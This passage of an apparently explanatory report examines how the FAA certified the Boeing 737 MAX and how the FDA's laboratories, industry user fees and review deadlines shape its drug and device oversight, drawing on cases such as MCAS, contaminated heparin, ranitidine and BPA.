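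The MAX was certified as an amendment to an old design, so Boeing had to show compliance only for what had changed and what the changes affected. Experts consulted by a special committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation consistently said that treating the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". The House staff agreed with the engineer that a fresh review might have led someone to examine MCAS together with the rest of the aircraft. The inspector general's first recommendation was to update the rule on amended designs. It was one of two recommendations that the FAA had still not completed when his office last updated its public record of the audit.

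### Studies of pilots' reaction times

Boeing's four-second assumption came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allowed one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. Unlike airline pilots, test pilots know which failure is coming. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study that supported the figures. Manufacturers could assume a one-second recognition time without justifying it, and had to justify only shorter times.

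Yet the FAA had relevant research. The review cites three FAA reports, from 1997, 2002 and 2005, in which private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Their report numbers show that the FAA's aviation medicine office, which runs a laboratory in Oklahoma City, published them. These pilots were probably less practised than airline crews, so the studies did not disprove the assumption for the 737. But NASA tested working airline pilots and published similar results in 2013, about four years before the FAA certified the MAX.

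So the FAA's researchers had good reason to doubt a number that the safety of MCAS depended on, but the number stayed in the guidance. The FAA's strong research centre did not help because its results did not reach the certification decision, and the certification staff included very few human factors specialists who might have brought those results in. More studies would probably have made little difference unless someone had the job of checking the guidance against them.

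Research that informs a regulator's decision is not always independent. The FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure while it was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, relying on whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

A more sceptical view is that the FAA could never have checked the aircraft properly, whatever its staff knew. Before either failure, the sociologist Downer (2009) argued in *Watching the Watchmaker* that regulators of advanced technology face an unavoidable "epistemic barrier". Deciding which failures are worth testing and whether a test resembles real use takes tacit knowledge, which engineers learn largely by working on the product and can't fully write down for an outsider. Regulators therefore hand technical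 questions to these engineers and judge whether they deserve trust. *Trust and technology*, also by Downer, makes the same case. If he is right, saving money is not the only reason to delegate, and regulators would still need to do so if they hired more engineers.

The 787 battery fits his argument reasonably well. The rules could not settle whether driving a nail through one cell was a fair imitation of an internal short circuit, so someone had to judge. But specialists outside Boeing might have judged this better than Boeing did, so the relevant knowledge wasn't all in the company.

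MCAS fits less well, because it didn't take years at Boeing to understand that software relying on one sensor could push an aircraft's nose down if the sensor failed. Boeing could have written the missing facts on a single page. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists who knew them would likely have demanded further analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, and that this analysis would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. It also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design.

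That is strong evidence that regulators can check the machine, but the reviewers already knew which of many systems had failed. In 2016 an FAA engineer would have had to pick out MCAS from a very large pile of documents that played down its importance. Twice as many staff reading the same documents would not have been enough. The FAA's engineers also needed access to the design as it changed, and managers who would support them in a dispute with Boeing.

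Downer's account also implies that a regulator that mainly judges people should notice when those people are under pressure or have stopped telling it things. The FAA did badly by this standard, because it kept delegating to Boeing despite evidence that its trust was misplaced. Its office at Boeing had interviewed designees and recorded a finding of undue pressure. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, the agency had also required the two top officials of Boeing's ODA not to advocate for the company.

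Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that experts can know how reliable airliners are, but not how reliable reactors are, because airliners change slowly and fly so many hours that experience reveals their weaknesses. In his view, tests and calculations alone could not establish such low failure rates. The 737's long record is therefore good evidence about the parts Boeing left alone, but poor evidence about MCAS or a new kind of battery. A regulator with few experts should probably assign them to the new features.

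The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how an independent team of safety, systems and flight test experts evaluated the redesigned MCAS after the crashes. Its members came from the FAA, NASA, the Air Force and a Transportation Department research centre, and none had worked on the original certification. The new software compares both vanes, activates only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly in November 2020.

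### Delegation after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but narrowed it. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must approve new members of an ODA unit, and before delegating findings on critical systems it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about pilot behaviour. The Act also permits larger fines for putting undue pressure on designees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such pressure and $12 million in the settlement that took effect in 2016, which were small sums compared with its 2018 gross profit of nearly $20 billion.

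The disclosure rule addresses the MCAS failure most directly, because the company no longer decides whether to tell the FAA about such a system. However, an expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024 that managers could still retaliate against designees in Boeing's reorganised unit, for example through their pay.

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, would take the checking away from the manufacturer. They count the 737 MAX among the cases that show the limits of mixing public and private regulation. They propose that governments set the required outcomes and license independent private regulators, from which firms would have to buy oversight. Engineers would then no longer approve their own employer's work. However, outside inspectors would face Downer's barrier just as the FAA does, and firms may prefer a lenient regulator, so the government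 would still need enough expertise to assess the regulators it licenses.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to make a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers, and found that the FAA's weak surveillance had contributed. The fault was in manufacturing, so a better design review would not have prevented it.

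The FAA capped MAX production after the accident and sent more inspectors to the factories. But in 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, so in 2026 Boeing employees still make certification findings on the FAA's behalf. In September 2025 the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, which it had stopped for MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. Boeing and the FAA issue the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA argues that this frees its inspectors to watch aircraft being built, and inspectors at that stage might have noticed the four missing bolts.

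## The FDA's own laboratories

The FAA's research on how slowly pilots react seems never to have reached the staff who certified the 737 MAX. The FDA has a better chance of avoiding that problem, because several of the centres that approve products run their own laboratories, and some of their scientists also review applications. But few outsiders have examined the laboratories' work closely, so most of the evidence that it improves the FDA's decisions comes from the agency itself.

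### What the FDA means by regulatory science

The FDA (2022) uses the term regulatory science for work on "new tools, standards, and approaches" that help it judge whether products are safe, effective and well made. The tools include laboratory tests, animal and computer models, and reference materials (samples of known composition for checking instruments). As the FDA describes it, companies develop products, universities study the underlying biology, and the agency works out how to judge the results.

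The FDA's research has a broader purpose than the NRC's confirmatory research. The FDA's *Strategy and Implementation Plan for Advancing Regulatory Science for Medical Products* (2013) also calls for regulatory science to help turn basic discoveries into "viable medical products" and to "speed innovation". The two aims often fit together, since a better test saves the company time and gives the reviewer clearer data, but combining them brings back a mild form of the Atomic Energy Commission's problem. The FDA doesn't develop drugs itself, but researchers who are supposed to speed products to market have less reason to choose an experiment that might stop one. Industry fees also pay for some of the work.

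### Where the laboratories are

The National Center for Toxicological Research (NCTR), which studies how chemicals harm living things, opened in 1971 in Jefferson, Arkansas. Its *2023 NCTR Annual Report* (2023) counts about 500 employees and more than 100 laboratories. NCTR approves no products, so it relies on the rest of the agency for questions to study. In April 2023 its director, Tucker Patterson, told its outside advisers that it had around 230 active projects (transcript, *Science Advisory Board (SAB)*, 2023). Most involved scientists from outside NCTR, most often from the FDA's drug centre.

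The device centre's Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories (OSEL) lists about 150 projects in four divisions, which cover mechanics, biomedical physics, the biology and chemistry of materials, and imaging and software (FDA, *Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories*). OSEL also advises the centre's other offices on devices under review or already on sale (Gaffney, 2012, *CDRH Science Office's Annual Report Highlights New Initiatives*).

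The drug centre has chemists who test the quality of medicines, and an Office of Translational Sciences whose staff review applications and do applied research. The biologics centre, which handles vaccines and cell therapies, also has scientists who do both.

Another group of laboratories mainly tests products for enforcement. A reorganisation in October 2024 moved them into the Office of the Chief Scientist, which also houses NCTR. They evaluated 4,397 samples in fiscal 2024, according to the office's annual report (FDA). Chemists at four international mail centres found that 75% of the parcels they analysed broke the rules, because unlabelled samples contained drugs such as fentanyl.

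### How a finding reaches a reviewer

The most direct route is a consultation. For example, a reviewer who doubts that a manufacturer's fatigue test imitates a beating heart can ask an OSEL engineer for an opinion.

More often, the finding reaches the reviewer as a standard. The FDA learns from its experiments, and from the data in many applications, which methods give reliable answers. It then writes this into guidance for companies, training for reviewers and its own review procedures. For machines that break up urinary stones with shock waves, FDA laboratory work showed how to measure performance. The agency put the procedure into its testing guidance, which eventually led to two international standards. A reviewer can compare a new machine's figures with those of older ones without knowing about the original experiments.

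The FDA's research can also help end a product's use. Scientists in the Office of the Chief Scientist worked with the FDA's food centre, under an agreement with the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, to study the toxicity of brominated vegetable oil, an additive that keeps citrus flavouring mixed into soft drinks. Their studies contributed to the FDA's decision to revoke the additive's authorisation in July 2024. The process was slow, as the FDA had allowed it only provisionally since 1970, and the European Union and Japan had already banned it.

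### The contaminant in heparin

Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract from pig intestines. Hospitals use it in dialysis and heart surgery. In January 2008 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began receiving reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients, and soon suspected heparin from the American company Baxter. The drug's active ingredient came from China.

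The bad heparin had passed the standard quality tests, which relied on how strongly a sample slowed clotting. FDA officials later told Congress's auditors that the agency lacked the instruments and expertise to identify the contaminant. In February they contacted five outside scientists, as the GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010) recounts. The chemists worked in roughly this order:

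1. They compared suspect and clean samples with nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique that distinguishes hydrogen atoms by their chemical surroundings. The suspect samples gave a signal that pure heparin doesn't.
2. By late February the FDA could screen for bad batches without knowing what was in them.
3. In early March it published its test methods. One used magnetic resonance. The other used capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how fast they move in an electric field.
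4. On 19 March the head of the drug centre, Janet Woodcock, announced the contaminant's identity and credited "scientists, both at FDA and in academic laboratories" (FDA (2008)).

The contaminant in the heparin was over-sulfated chondroitin sulfate, a modified form of a cheap substance from animal cartilage. The added sulfate groups made it behave enough like heparin to pass the clotting test. FDA investigators believed that Chinese producers of crude heparin had added it to cut costs.

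By March the FDA knew that at least ten countries had found the contaminant. Besides Baxter, 15 firms recalled at least 11 drugs and 72 medical devices. Because the test was public, manufacturers could check their own stocks. Firms that tested old samples found contamination going back to 2006.

The FDA analysed 94 reports of deaths but could not tell whether contaminated heparin had caused any of them, partly because many of the patients were already seriously ill. It also never found the original source of the contamination. China refused a joint criminal investigation, and two Chinese suppliers would not allow full inspections.

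Two of the five outside scientists had potential conflicts of interest. They worked unpaid, but both were paid consultants to two of the main firms associated with the contaminated heparin. One had also co-founded a third firm, sat on its board and owned part of it. About 30 of that firm's employees worked on the contaminant, some for up to three months. BioCentury's *GAO reviews FDA actions during heparin crisis* names Momenta Pharmaceuticals as a firm with such ties to a scientist. Momenta was waiting for the FDA to approve its generic version of enoxaparin, a drug made from heparin.

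FDA officials knew about these ties. They told GAO that there had been no time to deal with them, that their own staff could judge the scientists' input, and that the agency had made every policy decision itself. But the staff had not consulted the agency's ethics officials or lawyers, and the FDA never fully disclosed the scientists' interests. Margaret Hamburg, who became commissioner in 2009, said the agency had kept the heparin work separate from the review of Momenta's drug, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA again defends response to tainted heparin*. The FDA approved the drug in July 2010 and that October issued guidance on emergency help from outside experts.

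GAO criticised the risk to public confidence but did not allege that the FDA had granted an approval in return for the help. The scientists also found the problem within weeks, even though the finding embarrassed firms they advised. So the FDA seems to have depended on them without being captured. Still, with a better-equipped laboratory, the agency would not have had to choose between delay and a conflict of interest.

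### Ranitidine and the hot oven

In September 2019 Valisure, an online pharmacy in Connecticut with its own laboratory, told the FDA that it had found NDMA in ranitidine, the heartburn drug best known as Zantac. NDMA is a probable human carcinogen, and the FDA's limit is 96 nanograms a day. Valisure reported around 3 million nanograms in one tablet.

Three million nanograms is 3 milligrams, or 2% of the drug in a 150-milligram tablet. That is unusually large for a trace impurity, and the FDA's chemists soon suspected the test. Valisure had used a method the FDA had published for finding NDMA, a carcinogen, in other drugs. The method heats the sample to 130°C. Ranitidine contains the chemical groups needed to form NDMA, so the heat was producing the NDMA that the instrument measured.

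FDA chemists switched to a method that separates the sample in liquid and heats it less. They found far less NDMA. Many tablets contained about as much as a person might get from grilled or smoked meat, though some exceeded the limit. The chemists also mixed the drug with simulated stomach fluid and found no sign that it formed NDMA under normal conditions. In November 2019 the agency asked companies to recall any ranitidine above the limit, but left the rest on sale.

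But Valisure had also argued, largely correctly, that the ranitidine molecule was inherently unstable. Further testing by the FDA and others showed that NDMA built up in some tablets during normal storage, and faster in warm conditions, so a tablet could leave the factory within the limit and exceed it before a patient took it. On 1 April 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the US market. Many of the samples it had tested were acceptable, but it could not know how long or at what temperature the rest had been stored.

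The FDA later gave ranitidine and a placebo to 18 healthy volunteers at different times and measured the NDMA in their urine. Ranitidine did not raise the amount. This supported the earlier finding about the stomach, but the trial was small and could not test tablets stored for months in heat.

The FDA's laboratory did its job. It caught an error that could have discredited a legitimate warning, and it kept testing until the evidence contradicted its own first conclusion. The agency probably should have asked sooner whether the drug was stable in storage, since a drug that breaks down at 130°C might also break down slowly at 25°C. The discovery came from a small pharmacy that had used an unsuitable test.

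### A breast-imaging trial without patients

Mammography takes a flat X-ray picture of the breast, while tomosynthesis takes several from different angles and combines them into thin slices. To show that tomosynthesis can replace mammography, a manufacturer normally has to recruit hundreds of women and ask a panel of radiologists to read both sets of images.

In VICTRE, a study published in 2018, Aldo Badano and his colleagues at the FDA's device centre tried to reproduce such a trial by computer. They generated 2,986 virtual women, with breast sizes and densities typical of a screening population, and inserted a tumour mass or a cluster of calcium specks into some of the breasts. They then simulated X-rays passing through the tissue into a model of a Siemens machine. A computer program, rather than a radiologist, read the images.

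The researchers scored the program by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen image with a lesion a higher suspicion score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. They compared the gain from tomosynthesis with the gain in a human trial submitted to the FDA for the same kind of machine:

| Lesion | Gain in AUC, simulated trial (standard error) | Gain in AUC, human trial (standard error) |
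|---|---|---|
| Masses | 0.090 (0.008) | 0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcium specks | 0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

The researchers called the results consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcium specks in both trials. The two trials agreed well on masses, but for calcium specks the simulation favoured tomosynthesis and the human trial leaned the other way. That gap is about 2.3 standard errors, and one that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if both trials were measuring the same thing.

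One plausible reason is that the program was given the locations to check, while radiologists have to search the whole breast and can easily miss tiny specks spread over many slices. If so, a more realistic program might close the gap. But the researchers could see the gap only because someone had already run the human trial, and a simulation would be most useful for machines that haven't yet been tested in a human trial.

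VICTRE is still a good example of regulatory science. The FDA published the software, so companies can test a design cheaply before exposing anyone to radiation, and critics can change the assumptions. FDA reviewers who receive a company's simulation also have colleagues who know from experience how simulations can go wrong.

### Two readings of the same rats

Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, weakly imitates oestrogen. Many small studies by university scientists had reported harm in animals at low doses, while the larger studies that regulators relied on mostly found none. In 2012 the FDA and two government toxicology programmes set up a joint project, CLARITY-BPA, to find out why the results differed.

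In the core study, NCTR staff gave rats one of five daily doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, starting before birth. Dosing stopped at weaning for some rats and continued for up to two years for others. Other groups received either no BPA or a synthetic oestrogen, to show that the rats could respond to oestrogen. NCTR also sent animals and tissue from the same experiment to 14 university teams, who did not know which samples came from which dose until they had handed in their data.

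The FDA's scientists concluded that BPA had minimal effects. They found some damage at the highest dose, which was vastly more than people normally consume. At lower doses they found differences from the untreated rats, but no clear pattern. For example, among rats whose dosing stopped at weaning, mammary tumours were more common at the lowest dose but not at the higher doses. Making 500 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should produce about 25 false alarms by chance, so the scientists wanted to see an effect grow with the dose, or appear in related measurements, before they attributed it to BPA. In February 2018, while the core study was still in draft, the agency said the results supported its view that BPA's authorised uses were safe.

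Many of the university scientists disagreed. They reported changes in the brain, prostate, ovary and other organs, often at the lowest dose. Hormones can have stronger effects at low doses than at high ones, so these scientists thought the FDA could dismiss real effects by requiring a response that rose steadily with dose. They also argued that false alarms would have been spread evenly over the five doses, but the findings clustered at the lowest.

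They also objected to the experiment. Staff dosed the rats through a tube into the stomach, which is stressful and might itself affect hormones. Some critics thought NCTR's strain of rat responded weakly to oestrogen. In an earlier NCTR study, untreated rats had BPA in their blood at about the level of the lowest-dose group. Such contamination would make a real effect harder to see.

The clustering is the university scientists' best argument, but it is weaker than it looks because measurements on the same rats are not independent. One unusual group of animals could produce many odd results at one dose. The FDA's rule is sensible for most poisons but assumes part of what the two sides disagreed about. More data from the same rats could not settle the disagreement. The two sides would have had to agree before the experiment on what a low-dose effect would look like and how many related findings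 would confirm it.

Both sides had a stake in the result. The FDA had already told the public that BPA was safe, and several of the university scientists had built careers on its dangers. The FDA made things worse by announcing a conclusion before anyone had combined the core study with the university results. Even without industry money, a regulator's laboratory can find it hard to contradict its own agency. But the FDA shared its animals and data, as few companies do with the studies they submit, and this let its critics make a detailed case.

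European regulators were also divided. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the amount of BPA it considers safe to eat each day by a factor of 20,000 after reviewing a much larger set of studies. The European Medicines Agency and Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed with its method.

### The warning of 2007

In December 2006 FDA commissioner Andrew von Eschenbach asked the agency's Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, whether the FDA's science could support its future work. A subcommittee with members from industry, universities and other agencies answered in November 2007. Its report, *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (FDA Science Board, 2007), concluded that the agency could not fulfil its mission because its scientific base had eroded, it had too few capable scientists, and its computer systems were inadequate.

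The subcommittee found that inspectors still wrote reports by hand and that the email system had failed during an investigation of contaminated food. Fourteen people oversaw a cosmetics industry with $60 billion in sales. From 1988 to 2007, Congress passed more than 120 laws that affected the FDA's duties, while the number of employees funded by taxes rose by only 646, or 9%. Staff turnover in key scientific fields was twice that of other agencies. The subcommittee thought that some reviews of drugs and devices, funded by industry fees, might be an exception to the general weakness.

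The subcommittee also criticized how the FDA ran its research. Other agencies funded and directed much of NCTR's work. The subcommittee found no sign that the drug centre as a whole had ever had an outside review. For genomics, which FDA reviewers increasingly needed, the agency depended on a few senior people working more or less ad hoc. The subcommittee wanted a chief scientist with control over budgets, regular outside reviews of every centre, and a new group of at least 20 scientists to prepare for emerging technologies.

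The subcommittee's job was to look for gaps, and groups like this rarely recommend spending less. Its claim that American lives were at risk was a judgement, and it did not estimate how many. It is harder to dismiss its finding that reviews over the previous fifty years had reached similar conclusions and that the agency had consistently failed to make the changes.

Senator Edward Kennedy called the report a "wake-up call", and Congress passed a delayed budget bill within a week of the presentation, Formulary Watch reported. The FDA got an Office of the Chief Scientist, but Congress had ordered it two months before the report, ten years after someone first proposed the role to the Science Board. The law required the office to "oversee, coordinate, and ensure quality" of research inside the agency, which is a weaker power than controlling the research budget.

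In 2012 the Science Board planned to revisit the findings (Gaffney, *Agency Deficiencies Focus of Newly Proposed Scientific Subcommittee*, 2012). By mid-2013 a new subcommittee was evaluating progress (The Gray Sheet, *Science Board Investigates How FDA Has Responded To Critical 2007 Report*, 2013). After criticism from the board, the device centre also set up an internal group to prioritise its science. NCTR's outside advisers now review its divisions one at a time and hear from the product centres about those centres' needs.

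### Whether laboratory work improves reviews

The FDA's laboratory research plausibly improves its reviewers' decisions, but the agency has mostly supported this claim with examples that it chose. Its annual reports describe successes, and its published measures count activity, which for NCTR means publications, key projects and subscriptions to its email bulletins. NCTR published 120 papers in 2023, down from about 150 a year previously, but this doesn't show whether reviewers' decisions got better or worse.

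Heparin is the best-documented success because GAO investigated it independently. In that case, laboratory work helped the FDA respond to an emergency rather than review an application. The ranitidine case also concerned a drug that had been on sale for decades. VICTRE is more relevant to reviews, but a published comparison with one human trial doesn't show that any reviewer has since made a better decision.

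Comparing products with and without laboratory involvement would not settle the question either. Reviewers are more likely to consult a laboratory about difficult products, which might have more safety problems later even if the advice was excellent. The FDA could learn more by having reviewers record, before and after each consultation, what they intend to ask the company or decide. If the answers rarely changed, help with reviews would be a weak reason to keep the laboratory, though it might still help the agency attract good staff. That benefit is also uncertain, since the agency had trouble keeping scientists in 2007 despite its laboratories.

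### After the cuts of 2025

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 full-time employees, nearly a fifth of the roughly 18,000 staff it had reported in 2022. The department promised that the cuts would not affect inspectors or the reviewers of drugs, devices and food, but it did not extend that promise to laboratory researchers or the people who order their supplies and maintain their instruments.

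The promise assumed that reviewing and research are separate jobs, which is least true in the centres where the same scientists do both. The damage is hard to measure from outside. The FDA's *2025 OTS Annual Report*, from the drug centre's Office of Translational Sciences, says the office kept up its work "even amid operational and scientific hurdles", but this is the agency's own account, written to present the year's accomplishments.

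Demand for the laboratories' work may be growing. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some others, in favour of computer models and lab-grown human tissue. Somebody has to check that these methods predict harm in people at least as well as animal tests do, and companies have an interest in the result. In 2023 about 41% of protocols at the FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research already came under the agency's programme for developing such methods.

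## Industry fees, review deadlines and staff moves at the FDA

Taxpayers fund the FDA's toxicology laboratories in Arkansas, but drug companies pay for most of its reviews of new medicines. Since 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) has let the FDA charge companies user fees in return for committing to review deadlines. Supporters credit the fees with ending long delays, while critics think they have made the agency answerable to the firms. Fees also pay for some research, including a programme on generic drugs.

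### Who pays the fees

Taxes paid for the entire FDA before 1992, according to *Why is the FDA funded in part by the companies it regulates?*, an explainer from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. Going by the receipts in the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, a company now pays about $4.3 million to submit a new drug with clinical data and about $404,000 a year for each prescription drug product it already sells. The annual fees bring in about four-fifths of the fee revenue, so that revenue depends fairly little on how many applications arrive each year. Companies usually pay nothing to submit a drug for a rare disease, and a small company's first application can also be free.

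The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) gives the amounts Congress approved for fiscal 2026:

| Programme | Total ($ million) | From fees ($ million) | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs | 2,498 | 1,813 | 73% |
| Biologics | 601 | 342 | 57% |
| Medical devices | 914 | 459 | 50% |
| Tobacco | 688 | 688 | 100% |
| Food | 1,185 | 13 | 1% |
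| Toxicological research | 72 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole agency | 7,069 | 3,641 | 52% |

Industry fees cover a slightly higher share of spending on prescription drug review alone. In 2025 they covered 77% of the $1.76 billion the FDA spent on these reviews, which took the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

By law, the FDA can use the fees only if it also spends at least as much tax money on drug reviews as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 that minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million. But because the minimum rises only with inflation, Congress can leave most of the growth in funding to industry. Between 2021 and 2026 the FDA's fee income rose by 32% and its tax funding by 4%.

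The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which considers the FDA as a model for regulating AI, warns that fees can make a regulator "beholden to industry motives". It objects that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay. This is only partly right. The agency sends its financial reports to Congress, and all the payments go into one pool, so a firm can't withhold its fee over a decision it dislikes. The companies have more leverage when the fees come up for renewal.

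### The five-year negotiation

The FDA's authority to collect fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry's trade associations over a commitment letter that sets its performance goals, and Congress then passes a law to renew the fees. The central goal is to decide on 90% of applications for new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. For novel drugs, these periods begin after a two-month initial check.

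The FDA can still refuse a drug after the company pays the fee. "It does not buy yes," says Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*. If the fees lapsed, the agency would lose most of its money for drug reviews. *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that lawmakers therefore regard the renewal as a bill they must pass. They also use it to make other changes to drug regulation.

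The current authority ends on 30 September 2027. Talks on the next version, PDUFA VIII, ran from November 2025 to May 2026. The log on the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry up to 8 January, and three with patient groups, consumer groups and others up to 9 January. Many of the industry sessions were small meetings on narrow subjects such as finance, so the raw count exaggerates the gap. But the two sides also had different roles. In March, FDA officials went through the draft wording of the agency's commitments on regulatory science with negotiators from Amgen, Vertex and the main trade associations, according to the minutes (FDA, 2026). In April, the agency gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed agreement, and the groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the minutes of that meeting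 (FDA, 2026).

The FDA released the proposed letter for comment on 14 August. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the agency would prioritize reviewing the plans for companies' main trials. It could extend a deadline once, by three months, to let a company deal with problems inspectors found at its factory. An outside contractor would study why applications fail on the first attempt. The FDA would also move some of its newer scientific methods, including computer models of how drugs act, from pilot projects to routine use.

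Part of the deal came from the FDA. The law implementing it would halve the application fee for companies that include data from an early US trial begun after 1 October 2027, and the log lists this kind of incentive as the FDA's "America First" proposal. FDA officials and industry negotiators presented the proposals together at a public meeting on 16 September, according to the agenda of the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026). The comment period closed a month later. The FDA must send the letter to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

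### Research on generic drugs

The FDA can spend PDUFA fees on research only if the research relates to reviewing drugs. Generic drug fees pay for a research programme with its own yearly agenda.

A generic is a copy of a brand-name drug. Its maker doesn't have to repeat the original clinical trials but does have to show bioequivalence, meaning that the copy delivers the same amount of drug at the same rate. Companies usually do this by comparing average drug levels in volunteers' blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy's average to the original's has to fall between 0.80 and 1.25. The test works well for most pills but poorly for skin creams and inhalers, which act before much of the drug reaches the blood. Makers of those products may need trials with hundreds of patients.

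Generic manufacturers have paid fees since Congress passed the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments (GDUFA) in 2012. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Generic Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, fees covered $578 million of the $734 million the agency spent on generics in 2025. Research is a small part of this spending. In the programme's early years, the FDA's outside grants and contracts under it came to roughly $20 million a year.

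The agency chooses and carries out the research roughly as follows:

1. It holds a public workshop and asks manufacturers, academics, patient advocates and others for topics. In its invitation to the 2025 workshop, the FDA set a deadline of 7 July for ideas about the following year's priorities.
2. It works with representatives of the generic industry "to determine" the priorities, as the FDA puts it. There were eight for fiscal 2025, according to the FDA's *FY 2025 GDUFA Science & Research Report*.
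3. It invites outside researchers to propose projects that fit the priorities, and does other work with its own laboratories.
4. It turns the results into guidance on how to prove equivalence for particular products, and discusses them with companies that plan to apply.

In one FDA-funded study, Bodenlenz and colleagues (2017) placed fine tubes in the skin of 20 healthy volunteers and measured how much acyclovir, a cold-sore drug, reached the skin from different creams over 36 hours. The brand-name cream passed the equivalence test when compared with itself, and another company's cream failed. The test is useful to manufacturers because it might replace a large trial with a small one, and to regulators because it detected a product that didn't match.

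Slides from the FDA's *FY 2025 Generic Drug Science and Research Initiatives Public Workshop* (2025) list drugs that had no generic applications before the fees. Sevelamer carbonate tablets, which kidney patients take, now have 15 applications, and a liquid form of the ulcer drug sucralfate has nine. The slides don't show how many applications companies would have filed anyway as patents expired and they learned to copy difficult products, so research may explain only part of the increase.

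According to the FDA, an official at the workshop argued that this research serves both manufacturers and patients, since easier development increases competition and reduces shortages. That is plausible for generics, because patients want cheap copies and the companies want to sell them. Most of the 2025 priorities aimed to make equivalence easier to prove, but one concerned impurities such as nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes the NDMA found in ranitidine, so the agenda isn't limited to getting more products approved.

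The agenda probably serves both groups where their interests align, and industry where they differ. For example, manufacturers have little reason to propose a study of whether certain approved generics work less well than the original drug. Anyone can suggest such a study, but only industry regularly helps decide the final list. The FDA could fairly easily address concerns about this bias by publishing the topics it turned down and who proposed them.

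### Deadlines and safety problems

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, tested whether the deadlines led the FDA to approve riskier drugs. They found that after the fee programme began, approvals bunched in the last weeks before the deadline. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times.

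Manufacturers' odds of later withdrawing a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline as for the other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). If companies withdrew 2% of the other drugs, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that they withdrew about 10% of those approved just before a deadline, while a ratio of 1.3 would mean about 2.6%. Withdrawals are rare, so misclassifying a few drugs could change the estimate a lot.

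Economists and a senior drug official at the FDA wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that they did not find the same effect in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and another group of colleagues published a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

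These studies could not assign drugs to deadlines at random. Difficult applications take longer, so the drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier from the start, and some would have had safety problems under any timetable. But the bunching of approvals suggests that the deadline changed officials' behaviour, and at least some of those decisions would probably have benefited from another month of work.

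The deadlines would probably cause the same problems if taxes paid for the reviews. Industry gets its influence by negotiating the deadlines, so the studies are relevant to regulatory capture, though Congress also wanted faster decisions.

### Reviewers who leave

Bien and Prasad (2016), in a research letter in *The BMJ*, searched public sources such as LinkedIn for the later jobs of 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 had gone to work or consult for drug companies.

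In 2018 the journal *Science* reported on a smaller group, 16 medical examiners who had worked on 28 approvals and then left for other jobs. Eleven of them worked for or advised companies whose products they had recently regulated.

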